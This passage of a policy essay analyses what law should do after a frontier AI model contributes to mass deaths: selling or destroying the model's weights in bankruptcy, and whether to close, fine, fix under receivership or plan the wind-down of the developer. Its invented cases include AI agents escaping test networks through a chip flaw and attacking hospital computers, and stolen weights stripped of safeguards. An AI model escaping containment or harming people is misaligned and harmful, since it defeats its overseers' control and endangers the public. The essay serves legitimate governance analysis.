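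| **Foreign-investment review** | Covers foreign buyers who gain control of an American business | Usually does not apply | Usually does not apply |
| **Export control** | Covers controlled technology going to foreigners | The same | Covers controlled know-how shared with foreign staff |

Merger control protects competition. In the United States, the buyer and seller generally have to notify the government of a purchase worth more than about $134 million and wait before completing it. The sale of Lark-3 would almost certainly qualify. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger when it hired nearly all the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its technology. The authority cleared the deal because it saw no threat to competition.

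Competition review could work against safety. Other frontier developers are probably the companies best able to run Lark-3 safely, but they are also the buyers most likely to worry a competition authority, while an inexperienced investor would not raise that concern.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases, including bankruptcy sales, for risks to national security, and the president can block them. In 2013 the committee let Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery company, while A123's military business went to an American buyer.

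A bankruptcy court has already approved the sale of a stake in a frontier developer. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned nearly 8% of Anthropic, and in February 2024 a Delaware judge let it sell the shares, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. FTX's customers stood to benefit from a high price, but CNBC reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and an Abu Dhabi state investment company became the largest purchaser. Anthropic was a healthy company with some say over its new shareholders. Larkfield's managers would find it harder to turn down a high bid because they need cash for creditors.

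Export controls could also keep Lark-3 from foreign buyers and engineers, though they would not prevent a sale to a careless American buyer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

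### Four outcomes for Lark-3

Larkfield's assets would sell for $60 billion, including $15 billion for Lark-3. In each case below, the secured lenders collect their $40 billion from the other assets, and the victims receive about 91% of the remainder, which is their share of the unsecured claims.

Suppose Lark-3 would earn any buyer $16 billion before the cost of safeguards. A buyer who intends to spend $1 billion on them can bid up to $15 billion, while one who intends to spend $6 billion can bid only $10 billion. The careless buyer would therefore win an open auction. If the law required every buyer to spend the $6 billion, the price would fall to $10 billion.

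| | Price of Lark-3 | All victims receive | A family with a $5 million claim receives | Main losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open auction** | $15 billion | $18.2 billion | $455,000 | Anyone harmed by the model later |
| **Approved buyer, with conditions** | $10 billion | $13.6 billion | $341,000 | Creditors, including present victims |
| **State custody, at full price** | $15 billion | $18.2 billion | $455,000 | Taxpayers and Lark-3's customers |
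| **No transfer** | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $114,000 | Creditors and Lark-3's customers |

**An open auction** is quick and keeps the service running. It is hard to defend for a model that has just contributed to 120 deaths, because the sale would raise more money for present victims partly by putting other people at risk in the future.

Selling to **an approved buyer** also lets customers keep their service, but someone has to decide who qualifies. At the least, a buyer should have to disclose its owners, hold enough money or insurance to pay for another accident, protect the weights from theft, and pass tests before putting the model back online. It should also need permission to resell the model, since otherwise it could sell to a buyer that doesn't qualify.

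Congress could give this task to an AI regulator or create a safety examiner in the bankruptcy code. It created a similar role, the privacy ombudsman, in 2005, after the bankrupt online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite promising never to share it. A safety examiner would need more than two weeks, so the government might have to lend the company enough money to guard the weights until the examiner finishes.

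Conditions on a sale do not always lower the price. In 2025 a non-profit run by the co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe bought the company's business and customer data out of bankruptcy for $305 million. The non-profit promised to honour the existing privacy policy and still outbid a drug company that had offered $256 million. But few bidders have a founder's attachment to a business, and stronger safeguards for Lark-3 could cost billions.

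Under **state custody**, the government buys the model or takes it over, and keeps it offline. If the government paid the full price, the victims would be as well off as they would be after an auction. The custodian might be tempted to use the model, as with a copy sealed for evidence, so Congress would need to choose a custodian with no intelligence or military role. A government that owned a frontier model might also be reluctant to impose strict rules on similar models.

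If there is **no transfer**, Larkfield deletes Lark-3 or a court bars everyone from running it. This protects the public best, provided no other copies exist, but the victims lose three-quarters of their compensation. The government could make up the loss by paying them $13.6 billion directly. That is $1.4 billion less than the price of buying the model, because none of it would go to the contract creditors. The much smaller Toysmart case ended similarly. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of the shop paid $50,000 for the benefit of the shop's creditors, and the customer list was destroyed.

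The choice between a conditional sale and no transfer should depend on whether the safeguards work. If independent tests show that a capable buyer can prevent Lark-3 from helping with chemical weapons, a conditional sale preserves a useful service and most of the money for victims. If the safeguards fail the tests, nobody should be allowed to buy it, and taxpayers should cover what the victims lose, because the ban would protect the public.

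## Should a responsible developer be closed?

A government could keep Lark-3 off the market and compensate the victims without closing Larkfield AI, so whether to close the company is a separate decision. Closure here means that a developer permanently stops building and running AI models because a court dissolves it or a regulator takes away its permission. A developer is responsible if its model contributed materially to mass harm, even if nobody at the company was careless.

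### Deterrence, repetition and condemnation

Mary Kreiner Ramirez, an American law professor and former federal prosecutor, argued from deterrence in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2005). According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Time to Kill a Few Corporations to Deter the Rest*, she considered the existing treatment of corporate crime "systematically impotent" and thought it might be time to "kill" a few companies to deter the others.

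Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion as a working business, but its assets would fetch only $30 billion if it were wound up. An accident does $2 billion of harm, and Larkfield pays that amount in damages. Its owners are left with $48 billion if it stays open and $28 billion if a court closes it, so closure costs them another $20 billion. The chance of such an accident is 1% a year, and a precaution would halve it. That precaution is worth $10 million a year to the owners if they face only damages, and $110 million if an accident would also certainly lead to closure.

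The heavier threat would deter more than the harm justifies. Larkfield would spend up to $110 million a year to prevent $10 million of expected harm, or withdraw useful products to avoid the risk. The threat would be proportionate only if the company expected to escape liability for about ten in eleven such accidents. Larkfield could not hide a hundred deaths, but it might often escape liability because claimants cannot prove that the model caused the deaths.

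In the largest disasters, closing the developer would add nothing to the owners' losses, because they would already have lost everything to the victims' claims. Managers might still fear losing their jobs, though many could find others.

The threat of closure may also encourage secrecy. *Preventing Crime by Reforming Corporations Rather than Fining Them* argues that a company facing fines can invest in concealing misconduct instead of avoiding it. A company that fears closure has even more reason to hide early warning signs. The law could reduce this danger by ruling out closure for accidents that a developer reports promptly, unless its managers knowingly took the risk. Nobody has good data on how strongly closure deters, because courts have closed so few large companies. Markoff found no listed company that had failed because of a conviction.

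Closure could also stop the company from causing another disaster, an aim lawyers call incapacitation. Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that this should be a main reason for punishing companies. He thinks the internal reforms that courts and prosecutors usually impose are complicated and of doubtful value, and that a clear ban is easier to impose and monitor. A ban can be narrower than closure. A judge might forbid Larkfield from testing hacking agents but let it keep selling a chatbot.

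Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Incapacitation*, replies that a company barred from its trade will go out of business, so even a temporary ban can become a closure. He also doubts that judges who struggle to reform companies would be any better at recognising the ones beyond reform. A time limit makes sense if the company has to use the time to change, since a company that is itself the danger would otherwise still be dangerous when the ban ends. Diamantis accepts closure as a last resort, for a company that neither penalties nor reform would make safe. This is close to Teachout's proposal to dissolve repeat offenders, but a repeat offender may still be capable of reform under new managers.

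A third reason for closure is public condemnation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Mary Ramirez and Steven Ramirez, also a law professor, wrote a book calling for a "corporate death penalty". They said that widespread fraud had caused the crisis and that there was no evidence prosecutors had even tried to bring charges, according to Washburn Law's *The Case for the Corporate Death Penalty* (2017). They argue in the book that some financiers "now operate above the criminal law" (quoted in Barak, *The Case For The Corporate Death Penalty*, 2017). If PG&E can pay $3.5 million for 84 deaths and carry on, the public may see the fine as a business expense rather than a condemnation.

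A court can condemn a company without closing it. PG&E's chief executive, for example, had to plead guilty in public to each death. Closure also affects only the people who own shares at the time. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that shareholders often recover their investment and more from companies that never pay for the harm they cause. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he proposes that liability for AI pass up through a corporate group until it reaches a company that can pay and, failing that, its individual investors. This would do more for victims than cancelling a subsidiary's charter.

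### What closure would destroy

Diamantis's main concern about closure is the harm to innocent people, beginning with employees. Employees lose less when an AI developer closes than when a steelworks does, because other companies want to hire the developer's engineers. Most of Character Technologies' staff, for example, went to Disney.

Closure achieves less if the staff can move to a rival that takes less care than Larkfield did. Supporters of closure can answer that if managers had ignored the engineers, the engineers were not the problem and might do safer work under better managers. This is a good answer if better-run companies hire them, but a court cannot ensure that they do.

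A careless buyer of Lark-3 could put it back into use even faster, so a closure order would also have to cover the model's weights.

If the developer were closed, savers whose pension funds owned its shares would lose money. They accepted that risk in exchange for a share of the profits, and a fund that spreads its investments can survive the loss of one company. If harm to savers ruled out closure, any developer could avoid closure by selling shares to the public.

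Users have a better complaint, because they did not agree to share in the consequences of Larkfield's conduct. A hospital that relies on Lark-3 to read scans, for example, would need notice and another supplier. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how customers would cope, because it lasted less than three weeks and covered only Anthropic's most advanced models.

Closing a developer could also leave too few competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what American companies spend on language models to build into their own software, with Anthropic alone receiving 55%. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and based the estimate partly on a survey. If one of the two developers closed, smaller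 ones might eventually take over its customers. But they would need time to obtain enough computing power, and meanwhile the other of the two would become even harder to close.

The worst time to close a developer is during the incident. If an escaped agent is moving between computers, Larkfield's engineers know best how it behaves and which records to check. Japan kept TEPCO in business partly because the company's engineers knew the damaged reactors. A judge could close Larkfield in stages. A receiver would stop new training on the first day but keep paying the incident team until the danger had passed. The team might need bonuses to stay at a company that was closing, and some members might refuse to talk if they feared prosecution.

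### Would officials really close a giant?

A threat of closure works only if managers believe it. In the earlier example, the certainty of closure added $100 million a year to the value of the precaution. If Larkfield's owners thought officials had only a one in twenty chance of carrying out the threat, it would add $5 million a year.

In October 2026 an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news website, argued that share offerings would make AI developers harder to control. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus warned that its models may take "harmful actions that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

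The article argued that Congress should postpone this sale, and those of other frontier developers, until it had passed laws on licensing, independent testing, liability and compensation. Once tens of millions of households held the shares through pension and index funds, they would have a reason to oppose any slowdown. The article also argued that Anthropic's computing contracts would discourage it from pausing. The company had reportedly committed to spending at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

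Congress passed no such law. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the $518 billion figure came from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The public version of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Much of that spending falls after 2030 and it continues to 2045, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

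The author's figure of 80% for firm commitments is roughly right. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that, in the 2 November version, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing. That leaves about 76% that looks firm. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use, but from March it can leave its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

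Anthropic could afford these contracts during a short pause. It has to pay $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and a private sale of shares to business partners added $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds from the public offering at about $79.4 billion. These sums total about $237 billion, so the company could make a full year's computing payments with no revenue, though it would also have to pay its staff and other bills.

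Outside shareholders could not force Anthropic to hurry either, because its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure its systems were safe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow its work on frontier models unless its competitors do too. Competition may therefore discourage a pause more than the contracts do.

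Permanent closure would be much more expensive. Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, could owe about $43 billion under a guarantee if Anthropic stopped paying for leased equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) cites Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

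Closing a developer could also reduce what its victims receive. Suppose a developer with the same cash and contracts caused $200 billion of harm. Its $237 billion would cover every victim's claim. But if it closed and broke its contracts, its suppliers could also claim damages. Even if they rented the unused capacity to others at 80% of the old price, they would lose about $136 billion on the firm commitments. With no other assets or debts, the developer could pay victims and suppliers only about 70 cents on the dollar.

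An official who saw these figures the morning after a disaster would have strong reasons to keep the company open. Ramirez said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mary Ramirez on Flashing The Green Light to Corporate Criminals* that banks too big to fail would have to be broken up. Breaking up an AI developer is harder than dividing a bank's branches between two companies, because both halves of Larkfield would want Lark-3. If each received a copy, the break-up would double the number of companies able to run it.

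### Measures short of closure

A fine paid in new shares can be larger than the company's cash. John Coffee, an American law professor, proposed this "equity fine" in 1981. Suppose Larkfield has a billion shares worth $50 each but only $3 billion in cash, and a court wants to fine it $10 billion. Larkfield issues 250 million new shares to a victims' fund. The business is still worth $50 billion, but that value is now split among 1.25 billion shares, so each is worth $40. The existing owners lose $10 billion, and Larkfield doesn't have to dismiss engineers or sell data centres to pay the fine.

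Managers who own shares lose money as well. Coffee also hoped that an outsider might buy the fund's large block of shares and replace the managers, but this would not work at a company whose founders hold a majority of the votes. The fund would also profit if Larkfield grew, as PG&E's fire victims did while their trust held shares. A share fine cannot exceed the value of the company, so it does not solve the problem of a $1 trillion disaster.

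A court-appointed monitor inspects the company and reports to the judge, but the managers still make the decisions. At Larkfield, a monitor could read test results and interview engineers without warning their superiors. The judge has to choose the right subjects for inspection. PG&E already had a monitor when Paradise burned, but the monitor was concentrating on the gas business at the time because the company's earlier conviction was over a gas explosion.

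A receiver takes over from the managers and could stop a dangerous test the same day. Few people know how to run a frontier developer, and most of them work for its competitors or have recently left it. The court could appoint an experienced administrator to control spending and releases, with independent engineers as advisers. Ramirez herself would accept a trustee and new managers instead of closure in some cases, depending on how much closure would harm the economy or individuals.

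If only a few people were at fault, removing managers is less disruptive than closing the company. At a company like Anthropic, a judge would also have to restrict the founders' voting rights, or they might help choose their own successors.

A forced sale changes the owners but keeps the model and most of the staff together. The former owners keep the money from the sale unless the court takes it from them. If the buyer is one of Larkfield's largest rivals, the sale could reduce competition as much as closure would.

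A government that took the developer into public ownership, as happened with TEPCO, could keep the service running while it delayed or cancelled risky projects. Thomas suggests temporary nationalisation as a corporate equivalent of prison. Public ownership has the same drawbacks as state custody of a model.

A resolution plan would make it easier to close an AI developer. Since the 2008 crisis, the largest American banks have had to write such plans for their own orderly failure. Regulators can reject a weak plan, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks.

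In its plan, Larkfield should list every known copy of its weights, set aside a year's pay for the engineers needed in an emergency, and arrange other suppliers for hospitals and power companies. Each computing contract should let Larkfield pause without penalty if a regulator orders it to, much as the Common Dreams article proposed. Regulators could test the plan by having Larkfield switch customers to another supplier for a day.

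Officials may still abandon a plan in a crisis. Switzerland had a plan for winding down the bank Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. A plan for Larkfield would make the threat more believable by making it less harmful to carry out, but it would not guarantee that officials acted.

### Three accidents with 130 deaths each

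Three invented developers each contribute to an attack on hospital computers that kills 130 patients. All three are solvent and can pay the victims.

Ashdown was testing an agent on an isolated network that outside experts had approved. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in a networking chip and escaped. Ashdown stopped it within an hour and told the authorities the same day.

Brackley had already lost control of two agents that year. Its engineers asked in writing for the tests to stop, but the chief executive refused because a pause would have delayed a new model. The third agent to escape attacked the hospitals.

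At **Corran**, thieves copied a model's weights, removed its safeguards and used it for their own attack.

Ashdown should stay open. It should compensate the families, and every developer that uses the same chip should stop similar tests until someone fixes the chip. Closing Ashdown would leave the same danger at its rivals and give them a reason to report their own accidents more slowly.

Brackley is the only one of the three for which closure is a serious option. The court should remove its chief executive and any directors who supported the decision, appoint a receiver and impose a large share fine. Prosecutors should investigate the individuals. The receiver should report within a few months on whether new managers can run the company safely. If the owners resist the changes, or staff continue to hide escapes, the court should close the company.

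Closing Corran would not stop the thieves, who have their own copy of the model, and it would disperse the engineers who could help hospitals recognise the model's methods. How far Corran is at fault depends on its security. It resembles Ashdown if the thieves defeated strong protections, and Brackley if its managers ignored an audit that described the weakness.

| Fact | Suppose it changed | What should happen |
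|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Ashdown's directors had known about the chip's flaw | Remove them and put a receiver in charge |
| **Repetition** | A fourth Brackley agent escapes in the same way after the receiver's reforms | Close Brackley |
| **Continuing danger** | Corran keeps its next model on the same vulnerable servers | Suspend training there until independent testers fail to break in |
| **Replaceability** | Half the country's hospitals depend on Brackley | Impose the same penalties, but keep the service running under the receiver while hospitals switch |

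In this scheme, how easily a developer's service can be replaced affects when and how the developer is closed. If it determined whether the developer is closed at all, a developer could gain immunity by making hospitals depend on its service. Officials who cannot replace a service should require safer management at once and find another supplier, even if that takes years.

People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether to close Brackley. Suppose the new managers have made it as safe as its competitors. Someone who wants to prevent future harm then has little reason to close it, except to deter other companies. But a person who thinks punishment should match guilt may still want it closed, because the company put a release date ahead of people's lives.

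Ashdown did everything experts recommended, and 130 people still died. Some people may conclude that developers should fix the chip and continue, because the technology could save far more lives. Others may think that if careful experts missed this flaw, they will miss more, and that nobody should run such tests until developers can reliably contain the agents. The two groups disagree about how much risk of a far larger disaster the benefits justify, and closing only Ashdown would satisfy neither.

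They may also disagree about whether to close Brackley if its customers would move to a foreign developer that takes even less care, since closure could make the public less safe. Some people would keep it open for that reason. Others would object that every careless developer could then avoid closure by pointing to a worse one. The Common Dreams article proposes binding the rivals too, through domestic law and international agreements with inspections. Until such agreements exist, a court that closes Brackley risks sending its customers to the more dangerous company.
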